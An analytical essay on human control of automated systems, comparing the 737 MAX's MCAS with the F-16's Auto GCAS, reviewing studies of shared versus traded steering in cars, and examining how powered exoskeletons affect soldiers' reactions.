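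Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the 737 MAX, and the first officer had 361 hours in total. The sequence below comes from the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer afterwards (units) |
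|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Just after takeoff, the left sensor's reading starts to climb, to 74.5 degrees; the right one stays near 15. The captain's column shakes. | 5.6 |
| 05:39:23 | The autopilot engages at the third attempt and disconnects about half a minute later. | 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | The flaps are up. MCAS acts for nine seconds. | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims up for two seconds. | 2.3 |
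| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again. The captain trims up for nine seconds, which cuts it short. | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | The crew sets the cutout switches, at the first officer's suggestion. | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement, and the stabilizer stays still. | 2.3 |
| 05:41:49 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it isn't working. | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | The switches are back on. The crew makes two very short trim inputs. | 2.3 |
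| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts for about five seconds. | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recording ends. | |

The crew used the right switches 38 seconds after MCAS first acted. The switches worked as intended and stopped the stabilizer from moving further, but they couldn't reverse the movement MCAS had already caused. The stabilizer was still more than two units below its setting before the first activation, so the pilots had to keep pulling with an average force of 94 pounds to hold the nose up. The nose rose when both pilots pulled but sank when only one did.

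Cutting off the motor had also disabled the pilots' trim switches, which use the same motor, so they had to trim by cranking a wheel by hand. The loads on the tail grow with airspeed, which is probably why the first officer could not turn the wheel. The engines had stayed near takeoff power, and the aircraft passed its speed limit of 340 knots at 05:41:21. Reducing thrust would have helped, but the captain's display showed a speed well below the true one, and his column was still warning of a stall.

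The crew couldn't turn the wheel, so they presumably switched the motor back on to regain electric trim. This went against the FAA's instruction, and because the faulty MCAS used the same motor, it could then act again. An override meets the fourth condition if it either stops or reverses the action, but this accident suggests that stopping the action is sometimes not enough.

Investigators disagree about the sensor as well. The EAIB lists earlier electrical and flight-control faults on the aircraft that it thinks a bird strike could not explain, while the NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. On either account, one bad reading was enough to set off MCAS. The same reading had already raised the minimum speed that the autopilot was trying to reach, which led the autopilot to lower the nose.

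### The assumption of immediate action

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would act when it should not. Its engineers rated this as a "major" hazard, the category above "minor" and below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating matters because more serious categories bring stricter requirements for the design. It rested partly on four assumptions about pilots, which Boeing applied to all its aircraft and based on FAA guidance:

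- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it with the normal controls.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to remove any heavy force on the controls.
- They then follow the procedure that they have memorised for the failure.

The FAA's flight-test guide stated the third assumption as "the pilot will take immediate action to reduce or eliminate such forces". It concluded that heavy forces after a failure would not last for any significant time. The pilots of Flight 302 held against heavy forces for two and a half minutes after using the cutout switches.

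Boeing checked its rating with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this movement in service, so the column did not shake and the pilots' speed and altitude displays did not disagree. On the two accident flights, those warnings started between one and two minutes before MCAS did, so both crews were already working on a different problem when the stabilizer moved.

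The NTSB found that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions on any of the three flights, including the one that landed safely. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators told the victims' families that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". Because Boeing had followed the accepted method, other aircraft may depend on the same untested assumptions about pilots.

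Pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, but it is hard to call it a reliable safeguard because only one crew in three used it successfully. That crew flew the day before the Lion Air accident. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement as a runaway, but MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts that stopped whenever a pilot trimmed. The Indonesian investigation also found weaknesses in how the accident crew handled the aircraft, ran checklists and communicated, some of which had already appeared in training. The NTSB left the assessment of the pilots' actions to the national investigators.

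The safety board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers that assume an immediate and correct response to have to consider every alert that might accompany the failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots may respond differently. It also wanted the FAA to develop proper methods for testing such assumptions, and to require cockpit systems that show crews which action comes first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that there was no available way to estimate how likely human error was with a particular design.

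### A system that waits until the last moment

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when a pilot loses consciousness in a hard turn, becomes disoriented or concentrates so much on a target that they don't notice the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 deaths, and the system can prevent 98 percent of them. The laboratory helped develop the system, so the 98 percent figure is the developer's own estimate.

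The computer predicts the aircraft's path using satellite navigation, a stored terrain map and data on the aircraft's capabilities. It compares that path with the profile of the ground ahead. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where much of the testing took place, the autopilot acts the instant the predicted path touches the ground profile, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time. A disoriented pilot who realises the danger earlier can also start a recovery by hand.

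The developers worked to three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose, because fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive at targets. A system that intervened early would keep interrupting them, and they would eventually switch it off and lose its protection.

Waiting until there is almost no time left to pull up also leaves the decision with the pilot for as long as possible. The computer cannot tell a pilot who is flying low deliberately from one who has passed out, so if it acted earlier, it could override a pilot who still had time to pull up.

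The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. Neither count is recent, as Lockheed Martin's page still lists the system's June 2019 introduction on the F-35 as planned. The system is still in service, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade it, so the total may well be higher by now.

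### What separates the two systems

The most important difference may be the direction in which each system moves the aircraft when it is wrong. A false activation of MCAS pushed an airliner towards the ground shortly after takeoff. If Auto GCAS miscalculates the terrain, it pulls the aircraft up, which is usually safer but could spoil an attack or endanger a nearby aircraft.

MCAS was also easier to set off by mistake. A single faulty vane could trigger it, even though the aircraft already had a second sensor that would have shown the discrepancy. Auto GCAS combines position, aircraft performance and a terrain map. These inputs aren't fully redundant, so an error in the map could still cause a wrong response, but Auto GCAS's developers tested the combination thoroughly. According to Air Combat Command, they recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure.

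Auto GCAS and MCAS were both designed for a narrow purpose, so narrowness alone doesn't explain much of the difference between them. Auto GCAS does one thing in response to one danger and then stops. A pilot who overrides it does so once, with the aircraft pointing away from the ground. On the Lion Air flight, a stuck sensor made MCAS act every 10 to 25 seconds, and the captain had to keep overriding it while he dealt with everything else.

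In the first accident, knowing about the flaps or the cutout switches could have helped the pilots save the aircraft. Disclosure mattered less in the second, because the Ethiopian crew used the switches and still crashed. Telling pilots about a system is not enough if they cannot undo its effects after overriding it.

Boeing's own repairs support the same conclusion. After the Indonesian report, Boeing described a redesigned MCAS in which both sensors must agree before the system acts, a false reading can trigger it only once, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column. Boeing also updated its manuals and training. These changes make MCAS more like Auto GCAS in every respect except its purpose.

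### Why pilots trust Auto GCAS

Air Force researchers have studied Auto GCAS as an unusual case of people trusting a machine that can take over from them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) found that test pilots' trust depended partly on an absence of nuisance activations, a recovery that resembled what a pilot would do, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

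Test pilots are not typical pilots. Those in a related case study by Ho, Skoog and colleagues had worked on the system's research and development, and several of the researchers came from organisations that helped create it. The squadron that tested the system also had a personal reason to value it. According to Air Force Reserve Command, one of the squadron's pilots died in this kind of crash in 2001, in an aircraft without the system.

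The work with operational pilots is therefore more useful. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 142 fighter pilots and linked their trust to personal characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. Both relied on what pilots said, which is a reasonable way to measure trust but not to find out whether pilots override the system when they should.

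In an article from Air University, Joseph Lyons contrasts Auto GCAS with the cartoon paper clip that used to interrupt computer users. The paper clip annoyed people because it had no "shared intent" with them. Auto GCAS is designed to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, which the pilot also wants, so the pilot rarely has to question its purpose.

People can trust a machine that gives them no control, but in this case the same features seem to support both trust and control. A system that rarely interferes leaves the pilot in charge for most of the flight, and a recovery that looks like normal flying is easier for the pilot to judge.

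### Can a pilot consent in advance?

Lockheed Martin describes a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The F-16 headed for the ground until Auto GCAS rolled it upright and began to pull up. The student came round during the recovery and pulled harder, and both pilot and aircraft survived.

The unconscious student met none of the four conditions when the system acted, so one can object that no human control was present, even though the result was welcome. If a good outcome were enough for human control, requiring human control would add nothing to requiring that machines work well.

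The usual reply is that the pilot consented beforehand. A patient who agrees to an operation is also unconscious when the surgeon cuts, but few people would say the surgeon has taken over the patient's life. On this view, a pilot who understands Auto GCAS and takes off with it running has already decided what should happen, and the system carries out that decision when the pilot cannot.

This is a good reply for Auto GCAS, but only because the pilot can know in advance exactly what the machine will do and when, and almost any pilot would want it done. The pilot's consent is still weaker than a patient's, because the Air Force decided to install the system and military pilots generally fly the aircraft they are given. The Air Force therefore makes part of the decision, although a conscious pilot can still refuse any particular recovery.

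Advance consent also covers only the action the pilot agreed to. A pilot who accepts a pull-up before a mountain has not agreed to one caused by an error in the map. The Lion Air pilots could not have consented to MCAS because they did not know it existed. The Ethiopian pilots may have known about the fault, but that does not mean they consented to MCAS flying the aircraft into the ground.

Disorientation is a harder case than unconsciousness. A disoriented pilot is awake and may be certain that the aircraft is level when it is diving. A correct recovery can then feel like a malfunction, and the override is within reach. The designers left final authority with the pilot, so a confused pilot can cancel a manoeuvre that would have saved the aircraft, but an alert pilot can stop a mistaken one. One could argue that pilots should be able to agree in advance to have their own override ignored,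 as Ulysses told his crew to ignore his orders when they passed the Sirens.

Consent in advance is therefore a real form of human control, though the pilot exercises it before the stage to which the four conditions apply. It is strongest when the pilot can foresee almost exactly what the machine will do. Each additional trigger or possible response makes the machine's action harder to foresee, and the consent covers less of what the machine may eventually do.

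## Does sharing a steering wheel with automation keep a driver in control?

In simulators, drivers who steer together with automation often catch its errors sooner than drivers who let it steer alone and wait to step in. This is the best evidence for the idea that close coupling keeps people engaged. A driver who shares the wheel can agree or disagree with the automation from moment to moment, by giving way to its pull or resisting it, whereas an F-16 pilot consents to Auto GCAS before takeoff. But the same line of driving research has also found that drivers' feeling of control is a poor guide to how well they control the car, and that in some emergencies a hand on the wheel makes a crash more likely.

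### Two ways to divide the steering

In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the same control at the same time. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, also require the position of the control to remain the direct input to the vehicle. The steering wheel's position sets the angle of the front wheels, so the automation cannot turn the car without turning the wheel in the driver's hands.

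Most designs imitate a spring. The computer works out the steering angle it would choose, and a motor pulls the wheel towards that angle:

torque = stiffness × (recommended angle − actual angle)

Suppose the stiffness is 0.1 newton-metres per degree. A driver who holds the wheel 10 degrees away from the recommended angle feels a steady pull of 1 newton-metre, about the same as half a kilogram hanging from the rim. The pull disappears if the driver turns the wheel to the recommended angle. Abbink and colleagues call the stiffness the level of haptic authority. At zero the driver steers alone, and at a very high setting the automation does. In between, drivers can shift the balance without pressing anything. According to *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020), a driver overrides the automation by gripping harder and tensing the arms, and yields to it by relaxing.

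Other forms of sharing don't give the driver this power. Some systems electronically average the driver's input with the automation's. Koerten, Abbink and Zgonnikov (2022), in *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams*, point out that if the driver of such a car stamps on the brake and the automation does not brake, the car brakes only half as hard as the driver wants.

Traded control works like an autopilot that a pilot switches on and off, but in a car the switch can be the steering wheel. In one simulator version, the automation's authority dropped to zero once the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton-metres, about the force of a 100-gram weight hanging from the rim. Its authority gradually returned after the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. The driver feels very little through the wheel while the automation steers, then a sudden change when they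 intervene and another when they relax.

### The case for keeping hands on the wheel

The engineer David Abbink defends shared control in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), a written version of a debate that the three held in front of students for ten years. He argues that traded control gives drivers the monitoring job that pilots already find hard, although drivers are mostly amateurs and have less time to take over. Drivers who share the wheel can feel what the automation is about to do and where it performs poorly, and can respond with the fast reflexes that people use to balance on a bicycle.

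His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator study by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, in which the sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Every driver who had left the steering to the automation went off the road, while the drivers with shared control stayed in their lane.

Koerten and colleagues found a similar benefit with an accelerator pedal. They had 24 people drive on a simulated ring road in heavy traffic, for eight minutes each with manual, shared and fully automated speed control. At the end of the shared and automated sessions, they staged a silent failure, an automation error without warning, by making the computer register the car in front as 1,000 metres away. In the automated session, the car accelerated by itself. With shared control, the pedal only became easier to push, so the car sped up only if the driver let the pedal go down. Shared control led to fewer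 unsafe situations than full automation, but it was less effective at dissolving traffic jams, which was the system's purpose.

Drivers may also do better with shared control than on their own. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact with an obstacle. They hit it 15.2 percent of the time with shared control and 21.2 percent with manual steering.

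The comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues is less favourable to shared control than its abstract suggests. Eleven people drove a simulated course at 10 metres a second, with ten obstacles on each run. The driver could not see two of the obstacles, and the automation could not detect two others. The researchers compared shared control with an autopilot that the driver could switch off with a button, and with an "active safety" system that took over only when it predicted a collision.

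| Obstacles hit | Shared control | Autopilot | Active safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible to the driver | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
| Invisible to the automation | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Visible to both | 1 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 |
| Total | 6 of 330 | 10 of 330 | 22 of 330 |

Shared control had the fewest hits overall, but the advantage came from obstacles that the driver could not see or that both the driver and the automation could detect. The second row, for obstacles that only the driver could see, tests whether a human can correct a machine, and there the three systems were practically equal. Drivers began to swerve a little earlier with shared control than with the autopilot, 9.7 metres before the obstacle against 8.3, a gain of about 0.14 seconds at that speed. They also knew that the automation would miss two obstacles on every run, so they had good reason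 to watch for them.

### The motorcyclist experiment

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, May 2026) reports the experiment that bears most directly on meaningful human control. It compared what drivers did with what they felt, using questions based on the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived from tracking and tracing.

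The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, were students and researchers at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. They had no pedals, and the car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way country road, where they had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the oncoming lane. After practice and one manual drive, each completed eight automated drives of about 100 seconds, four with shared control and four with traded control, in random order.

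At some point in every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected them. No alarm sounded, and the car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The researchers changed this motorcyclist's position in the traffic from drive to drive so that participants could not learn where to expect the failure.

Four of the eight predicted differences between the two modes appeared:

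- Drivers reacted faster with shared control. With traded control they were 1.33 standard deviations slower, which is a large difference.
- They intervened more often with shared control, by 1.37 standard deviations.
- The car kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist. The shortest time to collision was 0.35 standard deviations longer with shared control.
- Drivers needed less force. Their maximum torque was 0.57 standard deviations lower.

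The two modes did not differ measurably in how much the driver and the automation pushed against each other, how smoothly the car moved, or how far it strayed from the automation's planned path.

The first two results partly depend on how the researchers measured them. They counted a driver as reacting when the driver's torque opposed the automation's under shared control, and when the driver took authority under traded control. Under shared control, a driver who merely stiffened as the wheel began to turn could therefore count as having reacted, perhaps before recognising the danger. The count of interventions has the same weakness, since a small push against a shared wheel is much less of an intervention than taking over the steering. The safety margin is better evidence because George and colleagues measured it the same way in both modes. It also favours shared control, but by much less.

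The faster reactions are still hard to dismiss entirely. Drivers in traded control could take over with a very light push, so lack of strength didn't slow them. Shared control seems to have helped drivers notice the machine's action and given them slightly more time to weigh it. The experiment guaranteed the third of the four conditions, independent evidence, because the drivers could see the motorcyclist for themselves. We can therefore conclude little from it about a display or sensor that provides the operator's only view of the danger.

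### Slower drivers felt more in control

After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to feel more in control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. The association was modest, but it means that drivers' feeling of control in this experiment did not match their actual control.

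One possible explanation is that drivers who feel in control become complacent and react late. George and colleagues think their data contradict this, because drivers using shared control both reacted faster and rated their control higher. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because their statistical model already accounts for the difference between the two modes. The result that needs explaining is about slow and fast reactions within the same mode. Drivers could react faster with shared control overall and still react late on the drives when they felt most comfortable.

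Their other explanation is that an early reaction needs only a small correction, which the driver barely notices, while a late one needs a big swerve. Participants gave their ratings afterwards, when they could remember rescuing the car. With shared control, drivers who fought the wheel harder also reported more control, an exploratory result that fits this explanation. If it is right, a system that lets drivers correct it early and gently may leave them feeling that they did very little.

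The finding could also be a fluke. The researchers tested 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings, and with that many tests there is roughly an even chance that at least one will look significant by accident. This result would no longer be significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The only confirmed prediction, that drivers felt less understood by the car when their torque and the automation's opposed each other more, would still be significant.

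Participants felt understood when the steering forces happened to suit them, but the car had no understanding of them. Its controller followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver. So a designer could presumably produce the same feeling by tuning a motor. That would be pleasant for the driver, but it would not give human and machine the compatible representations that meaningful control is supposed to need.

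Drivers rated their own responsibility high in both modes, and about equally so. The researchers had warned them that the system was still in development, that it might cause collisions and that they had to intervene. This probably made them more alert than someone who has just bought a car whose automation has a reassuring brand name. George and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample was small and uniform, that nobody was in physical danger, and that both controllers were deliberately simple, with none of the audible alerts that a real traded-control system might give. They state that a driver's perception of control does not prove that the driver has it, and they present the study mainly as a trial of their method.

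### Sense of agency

In psychology, the sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an action and its effects. A common explanation is that the brain predicts what an action will feel like and compares the prediction with what follows. When they match, the action feels like one's own. Inga and colleagues list this feeling among the things that a close union of human and machine should improve.

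Researchers measure the sense of agency in two main ways. They can ask people to rate how much control they felt, as George's team did, or they can use intentional binding, an effect in which people perceive the time between their own action and its result as shorter than it was. In a typical test, someone presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the gap. A shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of agency. This test avoids asking for an opinion about control, but it still measures the person's experience, not their power over the outcome.

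Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, used ratings to study how the feeling affects behaviour. Undergraduates inflated a balloon on a screen. Each pump earned them a little money, but the balloon would burst at an unpredictable point, and they would then lose the money for that round. Chen and Zhang measured willingness to take risks by how much participants pumped the balloons that did not burst.

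In the first experiment, with 55 people in the analysis, participants either pressed a key for every pump or started the balloon and let the computer pump every 0.3 seconds. They could stop at any time. They averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with automation, so automation made them more cautious. This may have little to do with agency, though. An automated balloon keeps growing while the player reaches for the key, so a sensible player would stop a pump or two early.

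The second experiment avoids that problem. The computer did all the pumping for all 43 participants, and only the way each balloon started inflating varied. At the highest level of automation, the balloon started by itself. At the two middle levels, participants pressed a key that the computer specified, on cue at one level and when they liked at the other. At the lowest level, they chose both the key and the moment. Their average ratings of control, on a scale of 1 to 7, rose from 3.8 to 4.1, 4.6 and 5.1 as automation decreased. The average number of pumps also rose, from 20.5 at the highest level of automation to 21.2 and 21.7 at the next two. Chen and Zhang calculate that the sense of agency accounts for the whole effect of automation on risk-taking.

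That effect is small, about one pump on balloons that burst anywhere between the 10th and 64th pump. Participants had the same stop key in all four conditions, and once the balloon was growing, stopping was the only decision that affected their earnings. Yet they reported feeling much more in control when they had also chosen how to begin. A confirm button could likewise make an operator feel more in control without adding any way to stop the machine.

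In the third experiment, a warning sometimes appeared when the balloon was about half full. The 51 participants knew beforehand whether the chance of a warning was 20, 50 or 80 percent. As that chance increased, the average number of pumps rose from 32.5 to 34.6 and 37.4, and ratings of control rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.7 and 3.9. Chen and Zhang interpret this as people taking more risks when automation is more reliable, partly because they feel a stronger sense of agency. But the number of burst balloons did not rise significantly. Players could infer from a warning at the halfway point how much room was left, so they may simply have pumped more by making good use of better information.

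### When the driver's hands cause the crash

Drivers may take more risks when they share steering with automation. In a study that de Winter and colleagues cite, people drove at an average of 113.3 km/h with shared steering and 105.7 km/h without it. Drivers may speed up because steering has become easier. A stronger sense of agency could also explain the difference, but nobody measured it.

In the debate, Joost de Winter argues that Abbink wants to keep the least reliable part of the system, the driver, in the loop. The gains in ordinary driving are tiny. On one narrow simulated road, drivers strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with shared control and 8.7 without it. A machine can keep to a lane very well by itself. De Winter also thinks drivers may lose track of whether a shared system is on, because its forces can be too weak to feel when the car is already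 on the computer's target path.

De Winter's best evidence concerns emergency steering. In a second simulator study from Bhardwaj's group, the automation steered around a pedestrian. When it worked correctly, some drivers with shared control still hit the pedestrian because their hands on the wheel interfered with the steering. A traded system that disconnected the steering wheel avoided this. De Winter assumes that such automation works in 99 percent of emergencies and steers into oncoming traffic in the other 1 percent. In 1,000 emergencies, he expects 10 collisions with the wheel disconnected, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak shared guidance.

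The calculation depends on the 99 percent figure, which he chose for illustration. When the automation steered the wrong way, drivers could sometimes save the car if they shared control, but not if their wheel was disconnected. But if real systems become that reliable in emergencies, the driver's override will cause more deaths than it prevents, and anyone who insists on it will have to defend it on grounds other than safety. Estimates of reliability can be badly wrong, as they were for MCAS.

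Supporters of sharing also acknowledge a gap in their case. In 2011, Abbink and colleagues found plenty of evidence for short-term benefits but little about long-term reliance or loss of skill. In 2022, Bastiaan Petermeijer, who takes the middle position in the debate, still saw little evidence that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally involved. None of the simulator studies described here lasted long enough to show whether drivers might, after months of use, keep both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

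### What designers can change

The most obvious design choice is how strong to make the guidance. Strong guidance keeps the car closer to the computer's path but makes the computer harder to overrule when it is wrong, while weak guidance gives little help. The right force also depends on the control and the direction. Koerten and colleagues removed the guidance from the brake pedal after people in a pilot study said it made them feel unsafe, because the pedal did not respond as they expected when they needed to stop. On the accelerator, they made the push to slow down ten times as strong as the push to speed up, so drivers could more easily resist a mistaken push to speed up, which is the more dangerous error. Force can also vary with the driver's behaviour. In the study of speeding, drivers stopped going faster when the guidance faded above a set speed.

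Designers can also make it clearer what the automation is about to do and why. From a pull to the left, the driver can tell where the car is about to go, but not whether the computer has detected a motorcyclist or misread a road marking. George and colleagues recommend adding visual or audible signals to the steering forces. Their participants said that gentle torque helped them understand the car, while strong torque and unexpected jerks felt intrusive. But more signals aren't always better. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) tested 32 drivers with a system that shared control during the handover from automation to human. The system improved safety on average, but it widened the differences between drivers when another vehicle braked suddenly, mainly because some found sharing control mentally demanding.

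Finally, drivers need to know who has authority at any moment and to be able to take it without a struggle. In the motorcyclist experiment, some drivers felt less responsible because the shared wheel seemed to force them into moves, while others gradually began to act like passengers when the automation steered alone. Petermeijer suggests choosing between shared control and traded control, in which the driver and the automation take turns steering, according to how much warning the system can give. On a motorway, where the system can alert the driver well in advance, traded control lets the automation do what it does best. In a city, the time a driver will have to respond is unpredictable, so he suggests that drivers either share the wheel or keep their hands close to it.

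## Does wearing an exoskeleton weaken a soldier's judgment?

Powered exoskeletons slow some soldiers' reactions, but nobody has shown that they weaken judgment. Researchers have mostly timed how quickly wearers spot a light or tested whether they can do sums while walking. These tests measure abilities that judgment depends on, not judgment itself. The best evidence that equipment makes soldiers worse at holding their fire comes from studies of heavy packs, which exoskeletons are meant to make easier to carry.

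An exoskeleton pushes on every step, roughly once a second for each leg, so the wearer could not consider each push separately. A driver who shares a steering wheel with an automated system feels an occasional pull and can resist it.

### How an exoskeleton times its push

The US Army and several universities have tested the ExoBoot, a powered boot from the company Dephy that helps the wearer push off from the ground. The wearer doesn't control it directly. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army study looks at how exoskeleton tech adapts to Soldiers* (2021), its computer has to work out whether the person is walking, as opposed to running or dancing, and how far through the step they are. Peng, Acosta-Sojo and colleagues (2022), in *Actuation Timing Perception of a Powered Ankle Exoskeleton*, describe how they programmed it:

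1. A sensor measures how fast the ankle is turning, and the software infers from this when the heel strikes the ground.
2. The software predicts how long the current stride will last by averaging the previous three.
3. The motor keeps a belt taut without pulling on it until a set point, normally 26 percent of the way through the predicted stride.
4. The motor then pulls the belt, which pushes the front of the foot down. The torque builds up for about a quarter of the stride and dies away over the next tenth.

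A walking stride takes a little over a second, so each push lasts about 0.4 seconds. The wearer chooses to walk, but the exoskeleton starts each push and times it using a prediction that may be wrong if the wearer suddenly changes pace.

Some newer controllers estimate the wearer's effort instead of the phase of the step. An, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Assistance Delay on Joint Mechanics and Energetics*, tested one on a hip exoskeleton with eight people. A neural network takes the last 950 milliseconds of movement from a sensor on the thigh and estimates the torque at the wearer's hip. The motor adds a fifth of that, slightly later:

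exoskeleton torque now = 0.2 × estimated hip torque a moment ago

The delay is at least 40 milliseconds, the time the computer takes to make and smooth the estimate. In pilot tests on level ground, wearers reported discomfort when the delay exceeded 320 milliseconds. In principle this controller can work without identifying what the wearer is doing, although An and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the three slopes they tested.

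### When the push is wrong

Small timing errors often go unnoticed. *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control* reports that a hip exoskeleton's software mistimed fewer than 1 percent of steps, and that wearers felt only a small fraction of those errors. The worst errors occurred when help with swinging the leg forward came late or not at all. Wearers had come to rely on that help, and its absence felt like a mild misstep.

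Errors matter more when the wearer is already off balance. *Systematic Evaluation of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Parameters for Enhancing Gait Stability* (2026) tested a hip exoskeleton on people as the ground was made to slip under them. Some combinations of force and duration overcorrected the backward fall and tipped the wearer's trunk forward, which left the wearer less stable than with no exoskeleton.

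Peng and colleagues measured how small a change in the timing of an exoskeleton's push people can feel. Their 15 participants, nearly all new to the device, walked five strides with one timing and five with another, then said whether the two were the same. On average they could reliably detect a shift of 2.8 percent of a stride, or about 30 milliseconds. They were concentrating on the timing and knew when each setting began, so a soldier watching a treeline would presumably notice less. Participants also answered "different" in 34 percent of the trials in which nothing had changed. In an earlier pilot, some people could feel a change but had difficulty telling whether the push now came earlier or later.

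The body can correct for an exoskeleton's error within a single stride. In *Users Maintain Task Accuracy and Gait Characteristics During Missed Exoskeleton Actuations*, Wu, Baum and colleagues had 15 people walk in ExoBoots while aiming their heels at a target on a treadmill. The boots skipped a push 32 times in 1,900 strides. Wearers still hit the target as accurately as before because they lifted the thigh higher in the same stride, a large adjustment of 0.95 to 1.46 standard deviations. The hip and knee were back to normal by the second stride afterwards. The ankle took about five strides, partly because the boots restored their torque gradually.

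This corrects the machine's error before the wearer has time to judge anything. In terms of the four conditions, the wearer can partly reverse the effect of a bad push without having considered the push or perhaps even noticed it.

Wearers' opinions of an exoskeleton change as its errors become more frequent. In *Impact of Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms on Step Characteristics, Task Performance, and Perception*, Wu and Stirling tested 22 people twice at each error rate, up to 10 percent, and had them score the exoskeleton boots from 1 to 5.

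| Pushes missed | Predictability | Likely to use again | Wearers outside the target zone on average (first run, second run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.93 | 3.95 | 4, 3 |
| 2% | 3.16 | 3.23 | 6, 4 |
| 5% | 2.66 | 2.82 | 3, 3 |
| 7% | 2.64 | 2.82 | 5, 4 |
| 10% | 2.53 | 2.14 | 3, 4 |

Ratings fell below the midpoint of 3 at an error rate between 2 and 5 percent, but the number of people who missed the target zone did not rise with the error rate. Wearers therefore seem to lose confidence in a boot well before its errors worsen their stepping. Stirling (2024) adds that frequent errors can lead people to compensate even when the exoskeleton is working properly, which wastes some of the effort it is supposed to save.

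### The patrol trial

The most relevant military experiment comes from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included the engineer Leia Stirling. *The effect of a lower-Body exoskeleton on physical and cognitive warfighter performance*, Bequette's 2018 master's thesis, describes a simulated patrol completed by 12 military participants. They wore a powered knee exoskeleton, the same exoskeleton switched off, or no exoskeleton, and carried a light or a heavy pack.

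According to MIT News' *Movement-enhancing exoskeletons may impair decision making*, participants carried packs weighing up to 80 pounds (36 kg) and followed a researcher over slopes and low walls, trying to keep a constant distance. They pressed a button on a mock rifle whenever a light came on and answered radio checks. In a harder radio task, they listened to three leaders report numbers of enemies and radioed back the total.

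MIT News reported in 2018 that seven of the 12 participants reacted significantly more slowly to the lights with the powered exoskeleton than without one, and tended to miss some lights. The journal article, *Physical and Cognitive Load Effects Due to a Powered Lower-Body Exoskeleton* (2020), reports five. Five is the safer figure because the article is the later and more formal account. It is still far more than chance would produce, since 12 separate tests at the usual 5 percent threshold should give fewer than one false positive.

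The number of participants who were slower does not show how much slower they were or whether the delay matters. Stirling told MIT News that a half-second delay is probably harmless on a sidewalk but could be a big deal in a military setting. The 2020 article does not settle what difference would matter for a particular task.

The trial also does not show that the motor caused the result for the lights. That result compares a powered exoskeleton with none, so it combines the effect of the motor's pushes with that of the frame's weight and stiffness. Participants kept pace best without an exoskeleton and worst with the unpowered one, so the frame seems to have made pace-keeping worse and the motor to have partly offset this. Bequette concluded that the powered device appeared to impose a cognitive burden, but that the mechanism was unknown.

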